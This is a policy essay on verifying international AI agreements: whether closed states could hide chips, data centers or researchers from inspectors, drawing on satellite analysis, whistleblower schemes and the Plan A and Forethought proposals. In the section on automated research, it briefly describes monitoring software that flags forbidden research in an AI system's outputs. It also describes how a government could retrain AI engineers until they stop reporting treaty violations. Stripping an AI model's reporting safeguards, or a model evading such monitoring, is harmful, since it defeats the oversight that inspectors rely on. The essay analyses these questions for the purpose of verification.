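A large AI data center is easy to spot in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the features to look for: huge main halls, usually with flat, pale roofs, surrounded by electrical substations, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with fans several feet across. A building of similar size with loading bays along its sides is probably a warehouse. Data centers in closed countries have the same features, and one of the paper's examples is an Alibaba data center northwest of Beijing.

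Analysts can also use satellite images to correct official statements. The study compared company announcements with images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, and found that the announcements did not match the images. Images taken over months show when builders break ground and when equipment arrives, whatever the owner has announced.

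But satellite images cannot show the chips or how many there are. The federation's method is meant for sites that use at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Smaller data centers may occupy ordinary city buildings and have no distinguishing features. Even large sites can lack some of the clues, because the power plant may be miles away and, in hot countries, the substations may be indoors. In the United States, analysts fill such gaps with building permits and local news, but in a closed state they may have only the satellite images.

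Epoch AI keeps a public database of large groups of AI chips, and its gaps give some idea of what outsiders miss. As of early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 10 to 20 percent of such groups worldwide, measured by computing power. It called its coverage of Chinese companies "particularly poor" and had found only about 2 percent of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. Secrecy in closed states explains only part of the gap, because American companies also keep commercial secrets. The database covered 43 percent of Meta's compute, 10 percent of the compute in Amazon's cloud business, and none of Apple's. But if the US government needed to know what Apple had, it could ask, and Apple could refuse only by going to court.

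Governments may have information that a public database lacks, but not always. In 2025 Bloomberg found plans for 39 data centers in western China meant to hold more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that people familiar with American investigations had not heard of the projects and doubted that any network could supply more than 100,000 such chips to a single country. If Epoch AI's later estimate is roughly right, smugglers had probably brought in more than that by the end of 2024. The plans do not prove that these data centers ever received their chips.

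### Power data and inspections

Electricity use can help reveal a large data center but is a poor clue to a small one. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Many factories use more, and about 500 data centers worldwide can already draw more than 10 megawatts, most of them for purposes unrelated to AI. In an open country, outsiders can often learn about a large new power connection from a utility's filings or from neighbors who object to it. A closed country's government can keep the filings secret and discourage neighbors from speaking out.

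A secret program might not need one very large building. Google trained its Gemini models across several data centers, and researchers keep finding ways to make distant sites work together. Spreading a program out makes it slower and more expensive and requires more people and construction, but each site is less conspicuous. This is another reason Scher and Thiergart prefer counting chips, though they also recommend monitoring data center construction.

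Inspectors who get inside a building can count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the rest of the work into confirming that a member is using its known data centers as it claims and confirming that it has no hidden ones. The paper describes six kinds of checks, from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programs, and treats satellite images as a less reliable supplement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues are optimistic that states could eventually make all six work, but nobody has yet built or properly tested much of the technology.

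Better equipment in known data centers would do little to help inspectors find an undeclared one, just as better counting of reactor fuel would not have exposed the enrichment work at Tuwaitha in Iraq. Even if inspectors suspected a particular building, the government might refuse to let them in, which it could most easily justify at a military site.

### Beijing Military City

In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a military complex about 30 kilometers southwest of Beijing. According to AsiaNews (2025), it covers at least 1,500 acres, and guards enforce a ban on drones and photographs. American intelligence officials believe it will be a wartime command center. NDTV's *China Building Military Facility 10 Times Bigger Than Pentagon* adds that construction began in mid-2024 and that satellite images show deep holes.

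Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council who edits the newsletter China-Russia Report, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could also hide a data center for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Webster notes that the site is far larger than a 92-acre campus Meta has planned in Louisiana, and that heavy security at a command center would surprise nobody. A nearby lake could supply cooling water and partly mask the heat. He also argues that training works best when all the chips are in one place, which would favor a single giant site.

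Webster admits that there is no public evidence of large AI facilities there, but adds that the Chinese government would conceal any. This makes the theory almost impossible to refute, because even if analysts found no cooling equipment, it might be underground. The theory would also fit many other large, guarded sites near water equally well. A command center explains everything that outsiders have seen, so it is much more likely.

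Outsiders still can't rule the theory out, and they might not be able to even under an agreement. China has a good reason to keep foreign inspectors away from the bunkers where its leaders would shelter in a war, whether or not there are any AI chips inside. The United States would have the same reason to keep inspectors out of its own command bunkers. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. But neither government is likely to sign an agreement that requires it to open its bunkers, and exempting them would leave each side with a place to hide chips.

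The best way to address this sort of suspicion is probably to account for the chips themselves. If inspectors could account for nearly every AI chip that China had made or bought, they would know that few could be under Beijing Military City, even without knowing what was there. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were missing, no amount of satellite photography would resolve the suspicion.

### How much could stay hidden

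The MIRI researcher expects inspectors to find the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all new ones. The researcher writes that "nobody knows" how many would escape, but guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of that range is below Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power already smuggled into China. Both figures could be right if a determined search would find most of the smuggled chips. This seems plausible, since many of them went to ordinary businesses with no particular reason to hide them from their own government, but the search would require the Chinese government's help.

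*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a more detailed estimate. Its main storyline, Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to move almost all AI chips into data centers that each can inspect, and they raise the permitted level of AI together. The group assumes that China cheats as much as it can.

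*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, explains that the two countries would easily find most chips, which are in enormous data centers. They would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The forecasters think this would locate about 98.5 percent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, in a podcast summary of the plan, estimate that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that governments could declare.

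The remaining percent or so is the problem. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the forecasters' estimate that a Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Their median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not accounting for the chance that someone detects the project later. The forecasters say they remain quite uncertain and that members of their team had different intuitions about secret projects.

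In the scenario branch that follows a secret Chinese project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.25 percent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

The same project looks much bigger as a physical site. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the servers, networking and cooling can roughly double that to 1.4 kilowatts. At that rate, 500,000 of them would use 700 megawatts, about as much as 640,000 American homes. If built in one place, the project would be one of the larger data centers in the world and several times the minimum size that satellite analysts can usually recognize. It would still use less than 0.1% of China's electricity, so national statistics would not reveal it.

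Newer chips would make the project less conspicuous because they need less power. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power a chip delivers per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If so, chips two years newer than the H100 would need about 270 megawatts (700 / 1.6²) for the same work. One of the scenario's authors still thinks other countries would very likely detect a project of this size. The author is more confident in the plan's later checks, which depend on technology that does not exist yet.

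### Could a quarter of one percent matter?

One argument against worrying about hidden chips is that AI progress has depended heavily on compute. In Plan A, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development, so the open projects have about 200 times as much compute as the secret one. Astral Codex Ten reports that the forecasters expect a secret project to need more than a decade before it could give China a decisive advantage. They therefore want to finish the hardest safety work within that time.

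One reader questioned why a secret project would need more than ten years to do one year's work, since without a deal, AI in the same scenario far surpasses people in 2031, only about a year after the agreement fully takes effect. An author replied that the secret project would have far less compute, and that Plan A deliberately relies on more chips rather than better methods so that there is less for a cheat to copy. The reply is reasonable, but it means the ten-year estimate depends on how well the members limit improvements in method, which are harder to count than chips.

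A small share of total compute can still be a large amount. At the end of 2025, xAI, one of the leading American AI companies, had about as much compute as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents. A secret project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have about three quarters as much. By 2029 it would be far behind the leaders, but the amount of compute a dangerous system requires matters most, and nobody knows it.

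Whatever the figure is, it is probably falling. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. If a secret project matched that rate for four years, its 500,000 H100-equivalents could do work that would have required 500,000 × 3⁴, or about 40 million, at the start. It might not keep up, because testing new methods at large scale also takes compute, although some research needs very few chips. A critic of *AI 2040* argued that researchers may discover an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware is enough, in which case restrictions on giant data centers would not prevent much. Others replied that most improvements so far have depended on large scale. If the critic is right, chip tracking mainly gives the members some extra time.

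The danger also depends on what the other members do, and the same hidden chips are more dangerous during a long halt than alongside a joint project that keeps advancing. If the other members stop, as MIRI wants, a secret project can catch up with them and eventually pass them. But if they keep advancing, a secret project with 0.25 percent of the world's compute falls further behind each year unless it can use their discoveries.

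The MIRI essay discusses how an international authority could gauge the risk from hidden chips. It could run a closely supervised project with only as many chips as it thinks a cheat might have, and see how far the project gets. The researcher has mixed feelings about this, because the authority might build what the agreement was meant to prevent, just to keep up with a rival that does not exist.

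A government could run a secret project for a while on chips it hid before the agreement began, but that stock would become less useful over time. Chips wear out, though MIRI knows of no good estimate of how quickly, and even working chips fall behind newer ones. To replace or add to its hidden chips, the government would have to take more from factories that inspectors were watching, and each delivery would give its partners another chance to notice.

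## Would insiders reveal a secret AI project?

A government that hid only a few chips could still use them to look for better AI methods. Peter Barnett of MIRI studied the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. About half of them took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026). Eight H100s cost roughly $250,000 in 2025 and, with their cooling and networking, use about as much electricity as ten American homes. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

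*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored buildings, but about two thirds of the innovations in Barnett's study needed less than that. The treaty would also limit research separately, and would enforce those limits largely through interviews and whistleblowers.

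A secret team could not produce a finished model from small experiments alone, so it would eventually want bigger computers. Developers report that many ideas work in small tests but fail in large ones, and the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code for large training runs at declared data centers, since an unfamiliar method there might have come from secret research. Barnett also looked only at innovations that ended up in successful models, so the study is a weaker guide to how many failed ideas a team must test first. Even so, a team could do a lot of useful research before it needed anything that a satellite could see. Until then, a leak would most likely come from the people doing the work.

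### How many people would know

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in companies' papers on three leading models. OpenAI listed 287 for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3, and Google 1,254 for Gemini. The companies defined "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out suppliers and the people who built the data centers.

Scher estimates that inspectors might need to watch a few thousand people worldwide if only the technical staff of the leading companies matter, and tens of millions if every software engineer does. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable figure. The number who drive progress may be much smaller. One informal guess is that if the 500 most important researchers stopped work, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate.

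A small workforce is easier for inspectors to monitor, because they can try to keep track of 500 people by name. But it also makes a secret easier to keep, and a government that could copy good published methods might need only a few hundred people.

But people other than researchers could also expose a project. Baker and colleagues list construction workers, guards, maintenance staff, chip and power suppliers, accountants and lawyers among those who would know about an undeclared data center. Many of them would not know what the computers were for. At Biopreparat, that kind of ignorance protected the secret, because only the purpose of the work made it illegal. But under an agreement that required members to declare every large data center, an electrician could expose a violation just by telling inspectors where the building was.

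### Travel limits on Chinese researchers

China has recently made it harder for its AI researchers to leave the country. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Beijing had long restricted executives of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields, but not usually staff at private technology companies. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that companies were asking top researchers to hand over their passports.

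By late September the restrictions also covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to 黃 (2026), *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. These relatives need permission even for a short trip. The article says this is not a blanket ban and that nobody outside the government knows how many families it affects. All these accounts rely on Bloomberg's anonymous sources, so they do not confirm one another.

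The government has published some of its rules, however. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that regulations that took effect on 15 September allow the government to stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules and endanger the country's "industrial or technological security". Under another article, Chinese citizens who commit acts abroad that endanger national security can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return, according to an August brief by the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC (2026)). A provincial government can decide this once an embassy has verified the facts. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that such offenses "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted". The rules might cover a researcher who talked to foreign inspectors at a conference, though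 no such case is known.

Beijing apparently restricts specialists' travel abroad to keep talent and technology at home. Officials became more worried after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later ordered Meta to undo, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). So the restrictions are not evidence of a secret project. But they would help protect one, and because they are already in place, the government would not have to attract attention by introducing them later.

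### Protecting people who talk

Proposals to encourage whistleblowers usually begin with a safe way to send a message. Encryption protects a message in transit, but it doesn't help someone whose computer the police have tampered with or whose desk is on camera. Baker and colleagues therefore want employees to meet inspectors in person, in a building near their workplace that the inspectors secure themselves. The government being checked would have to send relevant employees there regularly. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could identify an informant by how long they stayed.

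Employees could help even if they did not know about a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest letting them read their employer's declarations about their own work, on a computer whose screen neither the inspector nor the employer's representative can see. Suppose a company has declared that it used a group of chips for weather forecasts in March, but an engineer remembers using them that month to train a language model. The engineer has probably never heard of a secret project but can tell the inspectors that the declaration is false.

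A travel ban would not interfere with these visits, and surveillance would interfere much less than it does with email. Reprisals are harder to prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 employees visit the inspectors in a month and one of them reveals a hidden data center. If the police learn only that somebody talked, each visitor has a 1 in 200 chance of being the informant. If the police learn what was revealed, and only four of the visitors knew about the data center, each of those four has a 1 in 4 chance. A government willing to punish all four families does not need to identify the informant. Dividing a project into small, isolated groups limits what each person can reveal and makes informants easier to identify.

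The government would also choose whom to send, and it could send impostors. To detect them, Baker and colleagues propose checking the visitors against publications and social media, checking whether the number of staff is normal for the work, and asking questions that only someone in that job could answer. Each impostor could also reveal the deception. These checks might work well at a company such as Alibaba, whose researchers are known abroad, but they would work badly for a military team that had never published anything and the government had never mentioned. Baker and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether any whistleblower program could overcome a determined effort to keep workers loyal and ignorant of one another's tasks.

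Rewards for informants have worked well in open countries. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But US law also protects those informants from retaliation, and courts enforce it. In a closed society, sudden wealth would be dangerous to receive and hard to explain. To discourage false accusations, Baker and colleagues would pay only after independent confirmation of the report, so the informant might have to wait at home while inspectors searched the site. The government might also treat the offer as hostile, as Iran did when it complained about the American reward for information on its nuclear program.

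Asylum could protect whistleblowers from reprisals, and Scher would offer it to their families as well. It would most help the people now subject to China's travel restrictions. Vladimir Pasechnik was one of the few Biopreparat scientists who could travel abroad, and Ken Alibek defected only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. An offer of asylum for the whole family does little for a researcher who can travel only if a spouse and children stay behind. An agreement could require members to let AI researchers travel with their families, but a government that intended to cheat would probably sign it and then leave its secret staff off the list of researchers covered.

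Inspectors could also question researchers without waiting for one to come forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. People who have agreed on a lie may contradict one another, especially if inspectors question them separately about details. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This is a reasonable way to protect trade secrets from foreign inspectors, but in a police state it would put someone the researcher fears in the room. Iraqi officials avoided saying much even after Saddam Hussein ordered them to cooperate.

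Scher disagrees with Baker and colleagues about lie detectors. Scher would fund research to improve them, and argues that even a weak signal could show inspectors where to look next. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, though scientists have not established that the tests are reliable. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them. Their case is stronger for closed societies. Inspectors might use a reliable lie detector a few times a year, while the secret police could use it every week to ask employees whether they had talked to the inspectors. Scher recognizes a similar danger in other tools, such as monitoring software on researchers' computers, which a government could use for political repression.

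Resident auditors would depend less on insiders having the courage to come forward. Since 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, and Scher proposes the same for leading AI organizations. Auditors who spend every day in a laboratory can read its records and get to know its staff, who could talk to them without having to travel or send a message. The auditors would also notice if several of the best researchers stopped coming to work. They could ask where those researchers had gone, but could not follow them into a building that the government had not declared.

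Scher expects that outlawing the most dangerous research would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, because most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal businesses. Scher calls this figure speculative. The reasoning applies to companies and academics, but researchers on a project the government itself ordered would be more afraid of prosecution for revealing the work than for doing it.

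### The laboratory in Shenzhen

A recent Chinese project gives some idea of how well such secrecy works. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* revealed that a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which only ASML had previously been able to build. Former ASML engineers had copied the company's design. The prototype filled most of a factory floor and could generate extreme ultraviolet light, but it had not yet made a working chip.

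One veteran engineer received a large signing bonus and, to his surprise, an identity card in a false name. Inside, he recognized former colleagues from ASML who were also using aliases, and managers told him to call them by their fake names. Nobody outside was supposed to know what the engineers were making, or even that they were there. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled components from older machines, each at a desk with its own camera. Huawei coordinates a wider effort involving thousands of engineers at companies and institutes across the country, and keeps its teams isolated from one another. Staff on its chip teams often sleep at work and cannot go home during the week, and those with the most sensitive tasks have limited access to their phones.

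Despite the secrecy, two people with knowledge of the project described it to Reuters, others confirmed parts of the account, and four people described Huawei's role. Reuters did not name them, and the Chinese authorities did not respond. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) and a mid-2026 report carried by Euronext repeat the finding but credit it to Reuters, so the evidence for the prototype comes from those anonymous sources. Public records support some of the background. A team under Lin Nan, who once headed ASML's work on light sources, had filed eight Chinese patents on light sources in 18 months, and a research institute involved in the project had advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography specialists on its website.

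The sources may have had permission to talk, since Beijing could benefit if Washington concluded that its export controls had failed. But they also told Reuters that the machine was crude and lacked good optics, and that the official 2028 target was too optimistic. A planted story would probably have been more flattering.

The news came less than a year after the engineers finished the prototype, but about six years after the government began its drive for self-sufficiency in chips. Foreigners had plenty of time to respond because the machine was still years away from production. A leak about a secret AI model might leave much less time, since its owners could use it as soon as they trained it.

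There are other reasons not to expect an AI project to leak in the same way. China had not promised anyone that it would not build the machine, so the people who talked revealed a state secret but not a treaty violation. The engineers had also worked for years in the Netherlands, where former colleagues might wonder what had become of them. A secret AI project could recruit people who had never worked abroad. The sources also spoke to a news agency, which needed only enough detail for a credible story, whereas inspectors would need a location and the right to go there. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse, but no member has ever done so.

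### When machines do the research

In June 2026 Scher wrote that leading AI companies were working to automate their own research, and that people still mattered but the balance would probably shift a great deal within several years. A secret project currently needs both experts and computing power, but it will need only computing power once AI systems can do the research by themselves. A government could then run as many copies of such a system as its chips allowed.

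Inspectors could watch machines more closely than people. They could require software that scans all of an AI system's inputs and outputs and flags forbidden research. Few people would accept such monitoring of human scientists. But the software would work only on chips the inspectors know about. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so inspectors would have to monitor nearly every relevant group of chips to be confident that no machine was doing secret research.

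Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could also be required to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. Someone would have to remove that training, and that person might talk. But a closed society could give the job to one trusted engineer, who could test copies of the system privately until they no longer tried to report violations. Even a system that still wanted to report a violation would have nobody to tell if the government had cut its computers off from the outside world.

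The few people left in an automated project might reveal more than a scientist at Biopreparat could. Mordechai Vanunu needed photographs to convince the world about Dimona, and a single administrator in an AI project might copy enough experiment records to be similarly convincing. The project's managers would know this, and they could use AI to watch a staff of twenty far more closely than the KGB could watch thousands.

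Baker and colleagues expect that people may still build and maintain data centers even after machines have replaced the engineers. These workers would understand little of the research, but they would know where the computers were.

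## Running a secret project alongside a joint one

As of December 2026, no group of governments is building frontier AI together. The closest in name is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China and 28 other countries founded in Shanghai in July. Its members are supposed to promote international cooperation on AI and ensure that the technology is beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The stated aims do not include developing a model together. Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). By November China had ratified the agreement, and its Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members and described the focus as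 practical cooperation and capacity building, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026). Joining WAICO would therefore do little to help a government with a secret AI project.

The United States and China have agreed only to hold a government dialogue on AI, which their leaders decided to start in May 2026. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) welcomed the decision in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. But Sun, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, expects nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities to stay too sensitive for much mutual transparency in the near term, and would begin with easier subjects such as assessing risks. Joint development exists only in proposals, which differ widely in what they would let an autocratic member see.

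### What a member would see

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, makes an unusually concrete proposal, though Forethought calls it work in progress and does not plan to take it further. The proposal is based on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone, but major decisions such as releasing a model would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026)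 explains that giving other countries a say in only a few important decisions should make the plan acceptable to Washington and keep the project from getting bogged down.

China could join later by buying a stake and accepting the rules, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. China would then have votes in proportion to its investment. The founders would divide each finished model into encrypted pieces and have switches that could shut down the data centers, but China would hold none of the pieces and have no access to the switches. Private companies would do the research under contract and strict security, so China would probably learn little about their methods.

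Forethought designed the divided models and the shutdown switches mainly to protect the other founders from the United States, which would host half the data centers and might seize the whole project once it succeeded. A rule that applied only to autocracies would not cover the United States, the member best placed to cheat.

Forethought thinks a global project led by the United Nations would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China. But it thinks the project would also be less feasible, would require more concessions to authoritarian countries and could stall in the Security Council. China could use its veto there to block a finding against itself, as Moscow could under the Biological Weapons Convention. As a full partner, China could also reasonably insist on seeing the research it was paying for.

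Plan A, the AI Futures Project's recommendation for a deal between the United States and China, would show China far more. It is not strictly a joint project, because companies would keep developing their own models. Rodriguez and Cox write that each government would regulate its own companies while everyone could verify what the others were doing. But nearly all research on frontier AI would become public. Companies would train new models only in special data centers, where American and Chinese auditors would make sure that every experiment left a record. Anyone in the world could request those records, or rent computing power inside and experiment on the newest models. The finished models and some of the training data would stay secured. According to Astral Codex Ten, countries other than the two leaders would be something like observers, following the rules in return for access to the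 AI and a share of the wealth.

### Weights, insights and experience

A dishonest member could take three kinds of things from a joint project to a secret one: the trained models, the methods for making them, and people who know how to use those methods.

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model immediately, without repeating the research or the training. In the short run, the weights would therefore be the most valuable thing to steal. Suppose, for illustration, that a joint project can run a million copies of an AI researcher. A secret project with 0.5 percent as much compute could run 5,000 copies without supervision.

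Weights are also the easiest of the three to guard, because they are large files that a project can keep in a few places. Plan A would limit the data leaving its research data centers to about one megabyte a second. At that speed, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 12 days to send out. A theft over the network would take decades, according to Astral Codex Ten. That seems too long for a file of this size, but hiding the theft among data that anyone could inspect would slow it down, and future models may be much larger. A ten-page description of a new training method might take up 30 kilobytes, which could be sent in 0.03 seconds.

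*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by the RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines how to protect such methods. It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a better architecture, a way to clean training data, or a trick that makes a finished model run more cheaply. The researchers consulted 20 specialists in AI and security and identified 44 ways an insight could get out.

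They argue that insights are hard to contain mainly because an insight can be in many places at once. The same training method can exist as code on several laptops, in an internal document, on a slide for executives and in the memories of everyone who worked on it. Many engineers need to know it to do their jobs. Competitors can also work out some insights by studying how a product behaves.

The most important insights are not necessarily harder to steal than minor ones. The specialists thought someone could give away the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal but may be worth less.

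An insight also stays useful longer than a stolen model, which is out of date once a better one appears. A better training method can improve every model its new owner trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Anyone who obtained it before publication would not have gained a usable model, but could have made their later models much better. The new owner still needs chips, data and good engineers, so an insight is very useful to China but almost useless to a government that has none of these.

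People who work on a joint project learn things that papers may leave out, such as which approaches failed and how to tell early that a training run is going wrong. They will take that knowledge home. The secret laboratory in Shenzhen relied on engineers who had learned their trade at ASML, and the smallpox campaign gave Soviet specialists practice in handling the virus. A joint project can search departing staff for storage devices, but this doesn't stop them from leaving with what they remember. It could forbid them to leave, though few good researchers would accept that for long.

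The usual defense against leaks is to divide the work so that few people know all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this as the central principle for protecting insights, and think the basic steps would be a small burden for a company. Protection against the most capable governments would be far more disruptive, requiring isolated buildings, government vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. In a joint project, such protection would also keep members from seeing the work they joined to watch. Biopreparat divided its work in much the same way, so most of its employees could not have exposed it.

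### Research that reassures and leaks

Members of a joint project want to see its research so they can check that nobody is using the shared computers for something dangerous. A government that saw only a list of chips and an assurance that all was well could be deceived, as the scientists who toured Dimona were. But an auditor who understands an experiment well enough to judge it has usually also learned how to repeat it.

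Plan A gives a very rough guess of how much progress in algorithms would leak to secret projects. If nearly all research were public, about 67 percent would reach them. If researchers and auditors worked inside a secure area and could come and go, but only edited reports were released, the figure would be about 47 percent. If nobody could leave or communicate with the outside, it would be about 14 percent. The paper's writers say they are not security experts and would welcome better forecasts. The gap between 67 and 47 percent is smaller than one might expect because, according to Plan A, people leaving the secure area would carry most of the methods with them anyway.

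Supporters of research transparency prefer to publish research records. Outside scientists could then check whether a new model was safe, and governments would not have to rely on the companies they regulate. *total research transparency would be nice*, an essay in favor of the idea, gives the benefit in its subtitle, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Publication would also make it riskier to misuse declared computers, because a cheat could not predict which records outsiders would examine, but it would not help anyone find undeclared ones.

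Plan A's main answer to leaks is to rely on more chips rather than new methods. Companies would have less reason to look for new methods if competitors could copy every discovery immediately, and the two governments would favor improvements that are hard to pass on, such as large collections of training exercises or methods that work only at great scale. This approach is sensible, but nobody has tried to slow one kind of technical progress this selectively while speeding up another.

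One critic who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted the opposite policy. Only researchers with security clearances would have access to advanced methods, passing them on would be a serious crime, and Chinese and American officials would be constantly present in laboratories in each other's countries. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know any dangerous method, and that they are the ones best able to run a secret project. The critic answered that keeping the method from everyone else would at least delay its spread. That may be true, but it does not help with the problem of a cheating member, because the inspectors would pass the secrets to the government they were supposed to restrain.

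An agreement to stop developing new models would largely avoid this dilemma. Inspectors could count chips and check that large computers were idle or doing permitted work without learning new methods, because there would be few to learn. But a halt would also make hidden chips more dangerous.

### A member with half a percent

Suppose an autocratic member of a joint project has hidden chips equal to 0.5 percent of the project's compute and can use each of the project's methods as soon as it appears. People who oppose admitting autocracies would say that the other members are now helping a cheat.

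Their argument is strongest on the cost of research. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, but that figure excluded earlier experiments, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A member that receives finished methods from the joint project can skip most of those experiments and use its few chips for training. The smallpox campaign could give the Soviet military little new knowledge, but a secret AI project would keep getting new methods for as long as the joint project lasted.

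Better methods are equivalent to about a threefold gain in compute each year, as in the earlier estimate for hidden chips. The joint project starts with 200 times as much compute as the secret one. If the secret project receives all of this progress but never adds a chip, it can do what the joint project could do at the start after ln(200) / ln(3) years, or a little under five. If it received only 67 percent of the yearly progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, and discovered nothing itself, it would need about seven years. At 47 percent it would need about ten years, and at 14 percent more than thirty.

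Access to the research therefore makes a large difference, which supports the argument about subsidy. But after those five years the joint project would also have the new methods, and it would still have at least 200 times as much compute. The secret project can't catch up through copying alone while the joint project continues.

The joint project might pause. In Plan A it does so deliberately in the mid-2030s, when AI has reached about the level of the most brilliant people, and spends roughly ten years making sure that anything stronger will be safe. During that time the secret project would be trying to catch up with AI that wasn't getting stronger. The pause would be safe only if methods improved slowly. If they improved by a factor of only 1.5 each year (an invented figure), the secret project would need about thirteen years to catch up instead of five.

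The secret project might also find much better methods of its own, or use ones that the joint project has found and banned as unsafe. These methods would have to give it a 200-fold advantage to make up for its lack of chips. The whole field recently took five years to gain that much. DeepSeek is the best evidence that a smaller developer can do a lot with less, since its models competed with leading American ones on several tests after training on about a tenth of the compute. But that is still twenty times the half a percent that the secret project would have. DeepSeek also trained partly on the outputs of stronger models, which works better for following a leader than for passing one. Barnett's study found that many useful innovations began in very small experiments, but a commenter on Plan A estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is even roughly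 right, a small team could find many of the ideas without being able to benefit fully from them.

The member might also steal the weights, which would spare it the training and leave it only a few months behind, or however long it took to steal them again. It might not need to catch up at all if a weaker system could do serious harm, but there is little evidence on how strong such a system would have to be.

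In all these cases the project must also remain secret for years. The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10 percent chance that a secret project in its scenario would both stay hidden and move fast enough, and concludes that a government would do better not to try. One reader objected that China could gain even if the project failed, because the agreement would have slowed America down.

The objection is only partly convincing. An honest China would get that slowdown too, and Astral Codex Ten points out that a country that is behind benefits from an enforced tie. A secret project would put that tie at risk. But a leader who expected the deal to collapse after a few years, as many arms treaties have, might want a secret project ready for the collapse, even if it had little chance of winning before then.

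### What membership would reveal

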